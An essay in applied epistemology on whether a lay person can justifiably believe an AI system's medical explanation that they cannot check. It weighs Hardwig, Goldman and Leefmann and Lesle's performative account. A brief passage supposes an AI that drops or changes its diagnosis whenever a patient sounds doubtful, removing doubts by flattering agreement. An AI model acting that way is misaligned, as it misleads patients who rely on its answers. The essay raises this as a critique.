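# When a lay person is justified in believing an AI explanation they cannot check

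## What it means to believe an explanation one cannot check

A lay person is someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the claims of a given field. Everyone is a lay person about most subjects and relies on doctors, mechanics, teachers and reference books. People now also ask AI systems, which write fluent answers and give reasons for them on request. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have long debated when a lay person may believe an expert. Much of that debate also applies to AI systems, though some of the arguments rest on assumptions about human speakers that may not hold for a machine.

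Suppose a patient uploads blood test results to an AI system and asks what they mean. The system answers that they point to iron-deficiency anaemia. When the patient asks why, it explains that the haemoglobin is low, the red blood cells are smaller than normal, and a shortage of iron is the most common cause of this combination. The patient, who has no medical training, is satisfied and asks nothing more.

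The truth of the claim depends on the iron in the patient's body. The explanation is sound if its reasons are correct and support the diagnosis. Whether the patient is convinced is a matter of psychology. None of these settles whether the patient is justified, meaning that the belief is reasonable to hold. The claim can be false even if the reasons are good, because thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, also makes red cells small, and the patient may have that instead. The system could also name the right disease but cite an irrelevant blood value. Both answers might read equally well to this patient.

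*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. The user feels they have an answer without having judged it. That describes the patient well enough, but it does not by itself show that the patient did anything wrong, because a patient who believes a good haematologist also skips that judgement. According to the paper, the difference is that a language model produces convincing text without going through the processes by which people normally form, test and revise beliefs. Whether that difference matters to the patient depends on what justification requires.

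### Justification and defeaters

Philosophers disagree about whether believers must be able to tell what justifies their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* defines internalism as the view that a person has, or can have, access to the basis of a justified belief. Externalists deny this, and many of them hold that a reliable source or process is enough, whether or not the believer knows it is reliable.

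Two patients might have the same conversation, word for word, one with a system that reads blood tests accurately and the other with a system that writes just as well but is wrong half the time. Neither patient knows either system's track record. An internalist has to say that the patients are equally justified in believing the explanation, since everything they have access to is the same. An externalist can hold that only the patient with the accurate system is justified.

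Philosophers differ on whether a lay person must be able to access the justification for a belief. Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, want a justification that the lay person can access and offer to others who raise doubts. Tyler Burge also allows a weaker standing, entitlement, which believers need not understand or even be able to access, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tries to stay neutral on the question.

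New information, called a defeater, can also weaken or remove the justification for a belief. *Epistemic Defeaters* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of someone who adds a spoonful to their coffee from a bowl labelled "sugar", then takes a sip and tastes salt. The belief that the bowl held sugar was reasonable until that sip. Learning that the system had misread a digit in the upload would also be a defeater for the patient, even though the patient might still be short of iron.

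### Taking a speaker's word

Most of what the patient knows about medicine came from other people. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, in which one person comes to know something because another tells them. Most philosophers agree that testimony gives knowledge, but they disagree about how and when it does (Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*).

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a speaker's word needs independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a version in which hearers must have positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and nothing the hearers know may defeat them. Some reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general, while others require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

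Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who mentions growing up in Spokane. The hearer has no evidence about whether the stranger is trustworthy. Reid's followers would allow the hearer to believe the claim, while followers of Hume would advise suspending belief.

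Burge's Acceptance Principle, the best-known modern statement of Reid's side, is that a person is entitled to accept what is intelligible and presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge argues for it in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

Reductionists and non-reductionists both face difficult cases. A three-year-old surely learns from their parents before living long enough to collect evidence that parents are reliable, and a traveller seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to a hotel. Both cases are hard for reductionists to explain. Critics of non-reductionism cite an anonymous blogger whom nobody has a particular reason to doubt. They also cite a notebook dropped by visiting aliens, written in what looks like English, which reports that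 tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Believing the notebook seems foolish, even though the reader has no particular reason to doubt it.

An AI system's answer resembles the notebook in that it is intelligible text from a source very unlike the speakers from whom people learned to take one another's word. It raises doubts about Burge's step from intelligible writing to a rational source. Burge also ties entitlement to reliability, which creates a further difficulty. On Graham's reading, the capacity to understand and accept what others say must be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which it developed. The entitlement can persist outside those conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to think they have changed. But the patient knows that a machine wrote the answer, which seems to be such a reason, so the default right to believe it is at best weaker than the right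 to believe the stranger from Spokane.

Some philosophers go further and deny that the answer is testimony at all. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an act, that only a moral agent can answer for an assertion, and that nobody can hold a machine to account for its outputs. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), by contrast, argues that people already treat AI outputs as testimony, because they form beliefs and make decisions based on them and adjust their trust by subject, difficulty and past performance. (The paper is about AI reports of inner states, for which it asks fair evaluation rather than high credence.) How people use AI outputs does not settle the question, since they also rely on thermometers and trust some more than others. Even if the answer is not testimony, the patient loses only a default right to believe it and still has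 any evidence that the system is accurate.

Goldman gives a reason to look for that evidence whichever theory of testimony is correct. In his example, a driver resting with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing cars and believes the descriptions, then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. This fact about the speaker removes whatever right the driver had to believe the descriptions. A default right is also no help when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both.

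### Hardwig's problem

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes four ways in which a lay person falls short of an expert. A patient given a diagnosis, for example, has not carried out the inquiry behind it, is not competent to do so and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the evidence it produced, and may not even understand that evidence or how it bears on the conclusion. The patient can have only good reason to believe that the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis.

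Hardwig thought this was enough to make the belief rational. In a complex society, no one can learn everything known that bears on their beliefs, and it would be odd if people became less rational as their society's knowledge grew. A patient who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But Hardwig concedes that the right questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that only someone with the expert's training can tell whether a lay person's objection is good. The objection may still seem good to the lay person after the expert has rightly dismissed it. By the same reasoning, an answer may seem good to the patient when an expert would reject it, so on Hardwig's view the patient's satisfaction with the explanation about small red cells is little reason to believe it.

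In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described such trust as blind. Goldman objects that the word seems to leave the lay person with no rational justification for trusting the expert, even if it leaves room for knowledge. Hardwig had also maintained that the lay person's reasons show only that the expert knows the subject and are not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and argues that good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a belief is itself evidence for that belief. The reply is convincing in the patient's case, since someone who learns that a usually accurate doctor suspects iron deficiency should become more confident of it. Hardwig is still right that the patient depends on others, because the patient's reasons are worth something only if somebody further along the chain has evidence about blood.

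Leefmann and Lesle report three ways out of the problem, which they take from Hardwig's 1991 paper:

- Much of what lay people seem to know is not knowledge, because they lack the evidence that would justify it.
- People can know things without having any justifying evidence.
- The knower is the community of expert and lay person together, and neither of them alone.

It is hard to accept that a lay person who cannot check an explanation knows nothing, because scientists also rely on work they cannot check. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how a given number in it was obtained. If knowing the result required holding all the evidence, nobody would know it. Leefmann and Lesle build on the idea of shared knowledge and treat justification as something that expert and lay person produce together.

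The end of the chain of reasons is less obvious with an AI system. The people who studied anaemia wrote about it, and the model learned from what they and others wrote. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the products of testimony but not the standing of a testifier, and that this inheritance supports belief only if the corrections that kept the writing true to its subject survive training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources, exact wording or defeaters (reasons to doubt or reject a claim). If that is right, a medical author's rule about small red cells is more likely to reach the patient than the author's exceptions to it.

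### What the patient can and cannot check

Hardwig's problem is most severe when a lay person can check no part of an explanation, but few explanations are like that. Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the lay person cannot personally know whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the lay person may be able to find out whether they are true, at once or later. Some esoteric statements use words the lay person does not understand, while others are clear but still impossible for the lay person to assess.

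The patient can confirm that the haemoglobin figure is below the range printed on the laboratory's sheet. The claim that small red cells together with low haemoglobin usually mean a shortage of iron is easy to understand but esoteric. In Leefmann and Lesle's own version of the case, the patient is satisfied when a doctor replies that nothing else plausibly explains the unusual blood values. That reply is also esoteric, because the patient would have to know the alternatives to judge it.

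A statement can also change from one kind to the other. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only people with astronomical training could tell whether it was true, but on the day anyone outdoors in Santa Fe will be able to. A prediction that the patient's haemoglobin will rise after some weeks of iron tablets becomes checkable in the same way. A rise would be an imperfect check on the diagnosis because, as Leefmann and Lesle observe about treatment in general, patients sometimes recover for reasons unconnected with the diagnosis.

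The patient, then, can check only part of the explanation. This is better than being unable to check any of it, but how much better depends on which parts the patient can check. An explanation can report the laboratory results accurately and still give a false diagnosis, and the patient has to trust the step from those results to the disease.

### Two things an explanation may explain

The patient's "why?" is ambiguous. The patient may be asking why the diagnosis is true, which calls for an answer about blood and iron, or how the model reached it, which calls for an answer about which parts of the upload affected the output and through what computation. The reply about small red cells answers the first question. It could be medically correct even if the model had arrived at "iron deficiency" through a crude association with a single number and composed the argument afterwards. Conversely,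 an accurate account of the computation might show that the model had no good basis for a diagnosis that happens to be right.

A haematologist could largely ignore the distinction and judge the medical argument on its merits. The patient cannot, and instead treats the argument as a sign of competence in whatever produced the diagnosis. Whether the argument is connected to the process that produced the diagnosis therefore matters a good deal to the patient. Doctors also sometimes give reasons that played no part in their thinking, but a doctor who can give a correct medical argument at least shows some knowledge of medicine. A system that regularly writes correct medical arguments also shows a kind of competence, but the patient would need medical training to see that the arguments are correct.

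### Five views

Philosophers and AI researchers offer five accounts of what could justify the patient's belief. Leefmann and Lesle hold that an explanation justifies belief when it answers the listener's actual doubts. Goldman looks for evidence about the person or system that offers the reasons. Reliabilists tie justification to the reliability of the source, so for them a good record can be enough without any explanation. A more demanding view counts only the checks that the listener can carry out. Finally, researchers who study how to supervise AI systems propose having two systems argue for opposing answers, so that a listener who knows less than either can reach a justified verdict.

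## The view that an explanation justifies belief by answering the listener's doubts

Leefmann and Lesle call their account Performative Expert Testimony (PET), where the performance is an expert using their expertise to answer a particular listener's questions. On this view, the patient was right to ask why the blood results pointed to iron deficiency, and a satisfying answer from a real expert would have justified the patient's belief in the diagnosis.

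On this account, an expert must know far more about a field than comparable people do, or be far better at forming true beliefs about it. Leefmann and Lesle add that at least one person must recognise the expert as a good informant, so a hermit who knew everything about blood but told nobody would not be an expert. They look for the lay person's justification in the conversation that leads to this recognition.

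### How the exchange produces a justification

In their main example, a patient who feels perfectly well goes for a routine check-up, and the doctor tells them that they have a severe disease. A patient who simply accepted this would not know it, according to Leefmann and Lesle, even if it were true. Trusting the doctor relates at best to the doctor's general trustworthiness on medical matters and gives the patient no reason that concerns this diagnosis. A more typical patient asks for an explanation and is satisfied by the reply that nothing else plausibly explains the blood values. The justification arises in four steps:

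1. The patient voices a doubt about the diagnosis.
2. The doctor gives an answer that removes the doubt.
3. The answer gives the patient a reason to regard the doctor as an expert.
4. The doctor's standing as an expert gives the patient a reason to believe the diagnosis.

On this account, an explanation is acceptable if it removes the listener's doubts and if doing so gives the listener a reason to regard the explainer as an expert. Respect that the patient felt for other reasons would not meet the second condition.

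"Doubt" here covers objections, refusals to believe, and simple requests for clarification, so the patient's "why?" is enough. The listener decides which doubts are relevant and need not give reasons for them, because if doctors could dismiss a question by asking why it mattered, few patients could ever raise one. The listener need not speak, either. Someone who reads an expert's article may find that the author has already answered their doubts, and Leefmann and Lesle count this as a case of PET. An AI answer that deals with the patient's worries before the patient types them could presumably work the same way.

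The patient does not need to understand blood tests. Someone who could assess the doctor's own reasons would hardly need the doctor's word. The patient gains a different reason for belief, which is that the doctor was able to answer the patient's question. The medical content of the answer therefore matters to the patient's justification mainly through its effect on the patient. This claim is how PET avoids Hardwig's problem, and it is also the part of the account most open to objection.

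Leefmann and Lesle see a resemblance between PET and Howard Brody's model of informed consent. In *Transparency*, Brody (1989) argued that the legal standards of the time misled doctors about what consent required, and proposed that doctors treat it as a conversation. Among other things, his model requires that patients can ask about the doctor's reasoning and receive answers that satisfy them. PET adds the much stronger claim that such answers also establish the doctor's authority on the diagnosis. A conversation can respect a patient's right to decide about treatment even if the doctor is wrong about the disease, so the merits of Brody's model do not show that satisfying answers are a good reason to believe the doctor.

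The literature on experts also uses "performative" in another sense. Weinstein's *What is an expert?* distinguishes epistemic expertise, the capacity to give strong justifications for a range of claims in a field, from performative expertise, the capacity to perform a skill well. *Expertise* gives airline pilots, engineers and surgeons as examples of performative experts. The doctor in PET performs by explaining, which is closer to Weinstein's epistemic expertise.

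### Justification as the ability to answer doubts

PET is based on a theory of justification. Leefmann and Lesle hold that people are justified in believing a claim if they can answer others' doubts about it with relevant reasons. Justification then comes in degrees, because some people can answer more doubts than others. A haematologist can answer questions from both a patient's family and other haematologists, while the patient can perhaps answer only the family's.

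Justification is therefore relative to a community. The same reply can justify the patient's belief among relatives but not at a medical conference. The size of the community does not make a reason good, since many people may accept an appeal to authority that a few specialists would reject. Leefmann and Lesle give experts more credit because experts can satisfy both groups.

This approach to justification is older than PET. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* credits David Annis with perhaps the first explicit contextualist theory, published in 1978, which holds that a person's justification depends on their social context. In Annis's example, an answer that is good enough from an ordinary person would make a candidate in a medical exam seem to know far too little.

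A patient can also lose this kind of justification. If friends tell the patient that other people take the same blood values as evidence of a different disease, that report is a defeater, and the patient's belief may be unjustified until the doctor addresses the new doubt.

Leefmann and Lesle argue that lay people want justification in this sense because they have two interests when they consult an expert. They want true information without having to find it out themselves, and they want beliefs that they can assert in front of as many people as possible. Someone who asks an astrophysicist whether Pluto is a planet and accepts a bare "no" has a true belief but nothing to say to a friend who disagrees. If they had asked for reasons, they could have repeated them to the friend.

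The expert removes a doubt by finding the beliefs behind it and showing that they conflict with other things the listener believes. For instance, a patient with a painful knee may suspect a strain. The doctor can point out that pus is coming from the knee, which conflicts with the patient's belief that there is no inflammation. The patient can repeat this argument to anyone else who suggests a strain.

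Leefmann and Lesle, however, do not require the listener to be able to repeat the argument. If they did, a doctor's status as an expert would depend on how well patients could reproduce the doctor's reasoning. But the lack of this requirement is hard to reconcile with their theory that a belief is justified by the ability to answer doubts about it. A patient who no longer has doubts but cannot remember why has gone through a successful PET exchange, yet cannot answer anyone else's doubts and so has little of that ability.

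The account also has to explain why listeners don't keep doubting forever, since raising a doubt is much easier than removing one. Leefmann and Lesle reply that unlimited doubt would leave listeners unable to use sources they want to rely on. For example, a person who rejects a doctor's vaccine advice because they believe the pharmaceutical industry has indoctrinated all doctors cannot consistently accept the same doctor's prescription for antibiotics. Listeners who want to keep using a source therefore have a practical reason to raise only doubts that the source could answer. They also have a reason to raise the doubts they expect to hear from other people.

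### Trust, confirmation and reliable sources

Leefmann and Lesle developed PET because they found the existing accounts incomplete. They agree that it is often rational to trust experts, but they deny that trust gives the lay person a reason to think a particular claim is true. The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold describes "coping trust", in which people trust someone because doing so spares them anxiety or simplifies their reasoning. A patient might sensibly trust a family doctor's diagnosis of a cold for these reasons, but they are not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

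Paul Faulkner's theory seems to come closer. On his view, trusting a speaker can give them a motive to be truthful, and their trustworthiness is then a reason to believe them. Leefmann and Lesle object that this works only among people who share the trust. If a patient's friend doubts the doctor, the patient can offer only their own trust, which the friend doesn't share. The theory would be even harder to apply to an AI system, because it depends on a speaker who notices and cares that someone is relying on them.

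Linda Zagzebski holds that a lay person can have good reason to believe what an expert believes if they conscientiously judge that believing the expert is more likely than working the matter out alone to give them beliefs that survive their own reflection. Leefmann and Lesle object that this rests on the lay person's confidence in their own judgement of the expert and gives no direct reason for the expert's claim. PET does not obviously do better, because the patient still believes the diagnosis on the basis of a judgement about the doctor. The main difference is that this judgement follows a conversation.

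Doing without trust may also be harder than they suggest. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models an explanation as the explainer's search through a network of pieces of knowledge for a path from something both parties already know to the thing that needs explaining. According to the paper, this search can fail even in theoretically ideal conditions, and people will then fall back on trust. The problem is likely to be worse with AI systems, which represent knowledge differently from people. If this is right, some patients will be left with doubts that even a competent explainer could not remove, and under PET they would lack a justification.

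Leefmann and Lesle want to explain how a lay person can know that an AI diagnosis is right. A weaker attitude than trust might help a patient use the diagnosis, but it would not give the patient that knowledge. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists can rely on colleagues without trusting them, by assuming only that the colleagues are able and trying to report on the basis of good reasons. Machery compares this to a lost hiker who follows an unsure stranger's directions and asks again on meeting someone else. A patient could treat an AI diagnosis similarly and book another test, but would then believe only that the diagnosis might be right.

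Leefmann and Lesle raise several objections to independent confirmation. A patient who waits to see whether the treatment works may end up with a true belief and still be unable to explain it to anyone. A diagnostic manual may be too technical to use, and a second doctor may disagree with the first. The patient would also need a reason to believe a register of reliable experts. They add that a lay person who spent most of their effort on checking experts might as well have become one. This seems exaggerated, since looking up a doctor's qualifications takes minutes and medical training takes years. Leefmann and Lesle concede that Goldman's ways of assessing experts may work quite well in many contexts.

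They concede more to reliabilism. They accept that asking an expert is usually a reliable way to get a true belief, that "my doctor told me so" will satisfy many people, and even that the extra benefit of a PET exchange may be small compared with the effort. But they object that reliabilism leaves out two things: beliefs backed by reasons tend to be more stable than beliefs based only on trust, and lay people need some rational way to recognise experts. A reliabilist could agree that explanations are useful for both purposes and still deny that they justify the patient's belief, because a belief can be easy to defend even when it comes from an unreliable source.

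### Authority, agreement and excuses

Suppose the doctor answers the patient's doubt by saying, "I am the doctor and I know better", and the patient stops doubting. Leefmann and Lesle accept that the patient is justified, and knows the diagnosis if it is true, even though the doctor's reply looks like pressure rather than a reason. They add that only fairly credulous people would regard the patient as justified, so the justification does not extend far.

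This is consistent with their theory, but it fits badly with their claim that the patient who accepted the diagnosis without asking anything lacked knowledge because they had no reason to believe it. The patient who asks and is told only that the doctor knows better has learned almost nothing more, yet now counts as knowing. By the same standard, a sufficiently credulous user would count as knowing if an AI system answered "why?" by describing itself as highly accurate.

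Another worry is that PET turns knowledge into a matter of agreement. People can create marriages, laws and money by agreeing, but they cannot make a diagnosis true that way. Leefmann and Lesle reply that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification, and that only justification depends on agreement. If the patient has thalassaemia trait and enough iron, nobody knows that the patient is short of iron, no matter how many people accept the explanation.

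The reply answers the charge about knowledge, but it is less helpful to a patient deciding what to believe, because the patient does not yet know whether the diagnosis is true. The patient also needs to know whose doubts the explanation should answer. Leefmann and Lesle recommend as wide a community as possible, which would include haematologists, but in their own example they count an exchange as successful when only the patient is satisfied.

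Leefmann and Lesle also consider the objection that having no doubts, which is what PET describes, is not the same as being justified. The objection draws on Faulkner's distinction between explaining how a listener is justified in believing something and explaining how testimony justifies the thing believed. On this objection, the patient gets an excuse for believing the diagnosis, which they could give even if the diagnosis were wrong. Leefmann and Lesle answer that the exchange gives the patient actual reasons, which they can use both to defend the belief and to argue that the diagnosis is true. They add that the patient has no better way to justify the diagnosis in this situation.

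But the patient can repeat "nothing else plausibly explains these values" just as easily when something else does explain them. Whether the sentence is a good reason depends on whether the doctor has ruled out the alternatives, and the patient cannot tell. Still, good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion, so a reason is not a mere excuse just because a person could also give it when they were wrong. A more useful question is how often a false diagnosis would have come with an equally satisfying answer. PET does not address that question directly, although it contains an argument that false claims will eventually run into trouble.

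### The skilled liar

Leefmann and Lesle develop this argument in response to the hardest case for their view, a lying expert who removes all the listener's doubts by rhetorical skill. The listener would consider the resulting belief justified, but Leefmann and Lesle admit that nothing in the conversation guarantees that it is true.

Leefmann and Lesle reply that if a claim is false, its falsehood should keep producing doubts in the listener or the listener's community, and nobody will be able to answer all of them coherently. A liar persuades through a talent that the listener lacks, so when the patient goes home and a sister raises a new doubt, the patient has only the liar's words and cannot make them convincing. PET therefore tends to expose falsehoods, even though it cannot guarantee truth. In a footnote, Leefmann and Lesle concede that a deceiver would have a realistic chance of escaping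 detection by convincing the whole lay community, for example through the mass media.

The reply assumes that lay people will doubt false claims in particular. Elsewhere in the same paper, Leefmann and Lesle reject the default right to believe experts because lay people know too little to recognise what would count against an expert's claim. If that is so, the sister is in no better position than the patient. Somebody with medical training might ask whether thalassaemia trait has been ruled out, but the sister probably would not think to ask. Lay people may also doubt true claims. Leefmann and Lesle concede in another footnote that persistent disagreement between experts and lay people does not reliably show that the expert is wrong, since the two often talk past each other.

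Even experts can fail to doubt a falsehood. Uygun Tunç, in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, discusses the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who designed complete experiments and then invented the data instead of running them. His results aroused no suspicion because they went in the directions that the field's leading theories predicted. The fraud became public in 2011 and led to the retraction of 59 papers. Its exposure gives the claim about falsehood some support, but Stapel published many papers before his readers, who included trained psychologists, learned the truth. A patient who has to decide this week whether to start treatment cannot wait for doubts to accumulate.

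The case also shows that people may not doubt a falsehood that agrees with what they already believe. PET offers little protection against this, because its experts remove doubts by showing listeners what fits with their other beliefs. Listeners will easily accept a mistaken explanation that fits those beliefs well, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

The reply is even weaker when the explanation comes from an AI system. The argument about the sister works only if the patient can't draw on the liar's skill after leaving the clinic. A patient who has used an AI system can forward the original answer to the sister, or type in her objection and pass on the new reply. The sister may even ask the same model herself, which somewhat resembles the exception in the footnote.

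### Whether satisfaction is a sign of expertise

There is some experimental support for the claim that people infer expertise from a satisfying answer, though the view is partly about whether they ought to. In three studies reported in *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), a total of 1,853 mock jurors read an expert witness's testimony about DNA evidence. The jurors' satisfaction with the explanation was the most consistent predictor of how much expertise they thought the witness had and of whether they voted guilty, in line with the testimony. The witness's education affected ratings of expertise but not verdicts.

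In the third study, with 738 participants, the researchers varied the explanation. Both versions gave the same conclusion and the same basis for it, in about 850 words. One was clear and confident, and the other was hesitant and colloquial, with "like" scattered through it. Average satisfaction was 6.06 for the clear version and 5.67 for the other. Jurors who read the clear version also rated the witness's general expertise more highly, and those who gave higher expertise ratings were more likely to vote guilty. But the wording had no overall effect on verdicts, so the evidence that satisfaction leads to perceived expertise is stronger than the evidence that perceived expertise leads to belief. The jurors also had no chance to ask questions, and questioning is central to PET.

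The result is still awkward for PET, because the witness's grounds were identical in the two versions and only the delivery changed. Clear speech may be some sign of competence in a human witness, since people who understand a subject often explain it better. It is a weaker sign in a language model, which can write clearly whether or not the content is right.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that even when a person's replies convince a lay listener, they show that the speaker is familiar with the issues and good at arguing, but do not show genuine expertise. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He is arguing against Goldman's suggestion that a lay person can judge which of two experts argues better, but the argument applies to PET too. A defender of PET could point out that requiring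 familiarity with the issues rules out people who know nothing about the subject. But that goes no further than Hardwig's concession about obvious quacks, and it would not help much in choosing between two fluent explanations.

Another weak point is that patients can feel they have understood an explanation when they haven't. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* describes the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works much better than they do. Someone under this illusion is likely to stop asking questions too soon. In PET the end of questioning is a mark of success, so the account cannot distinguish a patient who has run out of good questions from one who never knew what to ask.

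### What PET requires of the expert

In PET, Leefmann and Lesle require an expert to have a true belief about the matter before answering any doubts, as well as to remove those doubts. Someone who states a falsehood, or who states a truth without believing it, is not an expert on that matter. For example, a doctor should collect the information needed for a diagnosis before telling the patient about it, and ideally the patient's doubts should not affect what the doctor believes.

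These requirements rule out the skilled liar as a real expert, but the patient cannot tell whether a doctor meets them. Leefmann and Lesle wanted a justification that lay people could access for themselves. The patient can feel that a doubt has gone, but cannot check whether the doctor was right beforehand.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system has beliefs. The requirement could be weakened to avoid this question, so that the system must only base its diagnosis on the blood values and keep to it unless the patient supplies new evidence. A system that changed its diagnosis whenever the patient objected would easily remove the patient's doubts by agreeing with them, but it would fail even this weaker requirement.

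Sincerity raises a similar difficulty. Leefmann and Lesle think questioning helps lay people judge an expert's honesty because the expert has to give a longer argument, which the listener can compare with other evidence and other experts' views. It takes a person effort to keep a long false story consistent, but a language model can argue at length for a wrong diagnosis about as easily as for a right one, so a patient learns less from the length and fluency of its argument. Comparing the argument with outside evidence would still help, but that is a form of the independent confirmation that PET was meant to make unnecessary.

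Human experts also want other people to recognise them as knowledgeable. Leefmann and Lesle rely on this interest to balance the relativism in their account, because a doctor who wants to keep a reputation as a good informant has a reason to give explanations that hold up. A language model probably has no such interest. The company that sells the model does want users to regard it as a good source, but the company can achieve this by satisfying them, and answers that users cannot check may satisfy them without being right. A doctor's explanations may also satisfy patients without being right if the patients never find out about mistakes.

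Some writers think an AI system cannot be an expert. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) holds that generative AI tools lack expertise, judgement and responsibility, even though many people now treat them as authorities when the tools summarise medical consultations or write programs. In PET, other people's recognition is part of what makes someone an expert, so a system has some claim to expertise if users treat it as an authority, but it must also have an expert's knowledge.

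A system might be an authority for the patient without being an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defines an expert as someone who reaches an absolute threshold of knowledge, while an authority only has to be better placed than the person who relies on it. For authority, the paper favours a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which requires that the authority actually is better placed, that the lay person recognises this, and that the authority can help that person reach their epistemic aims. An AI system could plausibly meet all three conditions for a patient with no medical training. The exchange about small red cells is good evidence that the patient recognises the system as an authority, and perhaps that the system can help, but it is much weaker evidence that the system is actually better placed.

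With a human doctor, people often close that gap by treating a good explanation as a sign of understanding. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) questions whether they can do the same with language models, and cites work on computer code in which the models' errors differed systematically from those of human programmers. A doctor who explains one blood test well can probably interpret a similar one, because both tasks draw on the same training. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern, the patient cannot assume the same of the model, and would need to know something about how it performs on other blood tests.

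## The view that the listener must find evidence about the explainer

Goldman considers a harder case than the patient's, in which two experts contradict each other and a lay person with no time to become an expert must decide which of them to believe. Goldman thinks the lay person should look for evidence about the experts themselves, such as who trained them, who pays them and how often they have been right. An explanation is one piece of that evidence. A lay person can use the same approach to decide whether to believe a single explainer.

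### Direct and indirect justification

An argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. A haematologist who read the system's explanation about small red cells could be justified in this way. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener cannot judge the premises but treats the way the speaker argues as evidence of expertise.

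Goldman writes a short speech for each kind of listener. A listener with direct justification can say that they personally see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. A listener with indirect justification can say only that the way this expert argues shows that she has more expertise than her opponent, so her conclusion is probably correct. The patient could honestly give only the second speech.

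That speech contains two inferences. The listener first infers that the speaker has expertise, because that best explains the performance. For Goldman, expertise means a large stock of true beliefs about the field and the skill to apply them to new questions. The listener then infers that someone with this expertise is more likely to be right about the current question. The first inference fails if something else, such as rehearsal, explains the performance just as well. The second fails if the expert has not used their expertise on this question, as when a tired doctor glances at a blood test and repeats the most common diagnosis.

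PET relies on a similar inference from performance to expertise. But in PET the objections come from the lay person, while in Goldman's case they come from a rival who claims to know the subject and may think of objections a lay person would miss.

### Dialectical superiority and demeanour

Suppose one doctor argues that a patient has iron deficiency and another argues for thalassaemia trait. The first doctor replies to every piece of evidence the second offers, but the second never manages to reply. The patient cannot tell whether any of the replies is correct. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority. He thinks the patient may reasonably take it as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first doctor has more information or a better way of using it. He says he does not mean mere debating skill, although, as Levy objects, a lay listener cannot easily tell the two apart.

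Speed and smoothness are weaker signs of expertise. A quick reply suggests that the speaker has met the objection before and thought about it, but it may equally come from a practised debater or a well-coached witness. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Such markets existed in ancient Greece, where the sophists taught rhetoric for money, and exist today in court systems where each side hires its own experts.

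A confident manner is a weaker sign of knowledge when people can buy the manner without learning the subject. AI companies likewise compete partly on how well their systems write.

### What a lay person can find out about an AI system

Goldman lists five sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

- the arguments that experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
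- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including credentials such as degrees
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Agreement among experts adds little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. The value of the other evidence depends on how much of it the patient can find.

The patient can read the system's arguments and object to them as often as they like. But DuVall points out in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026) that a language model has a quick reply to almost any objection, whereas a human expert with no answer worth defending would probably not offer one. The patient therefore learns very little from the fact that the system replied, but can learn more from a bad reply. If the system misquotes the haemoglobin figure, contradicts its last message or drops the diagnosis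 as soon as the patient sounds doubtful, the patient has a reason to trust it less without knowing any medicine.

An AI system has no degree, which Goldman treats as a kind of agreement in which established experts certify that someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. The nearest equivalents for a model are examination results and reviews in which specialists check its answers, and a patient can often find reports of both. These are weaker evidence than a medical licence, because a licensed doctor has also treated patients under supervision, while a model's score may belong to an earlier version or come from questions much tidier than a photographed laboratory sheet. DuVall accepts specialists' approval as a criterion but notes that it is easy to get, since someone who took all their opinions on microbiology from a magic 8-ball could get it if the answers happened to be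 right.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when the sponsor was a non-profit, compared with 5% when it was a drug company. A reader who knows nothing about oncology can look up the sponsor. A patient can also find out which company runs an AI system and how it makes its money, but cannot see whether those interests affected the answer. DuVall adds that a company could adjust a model's training to favour certain messages, and that human biases in the training text reach the model in any case.

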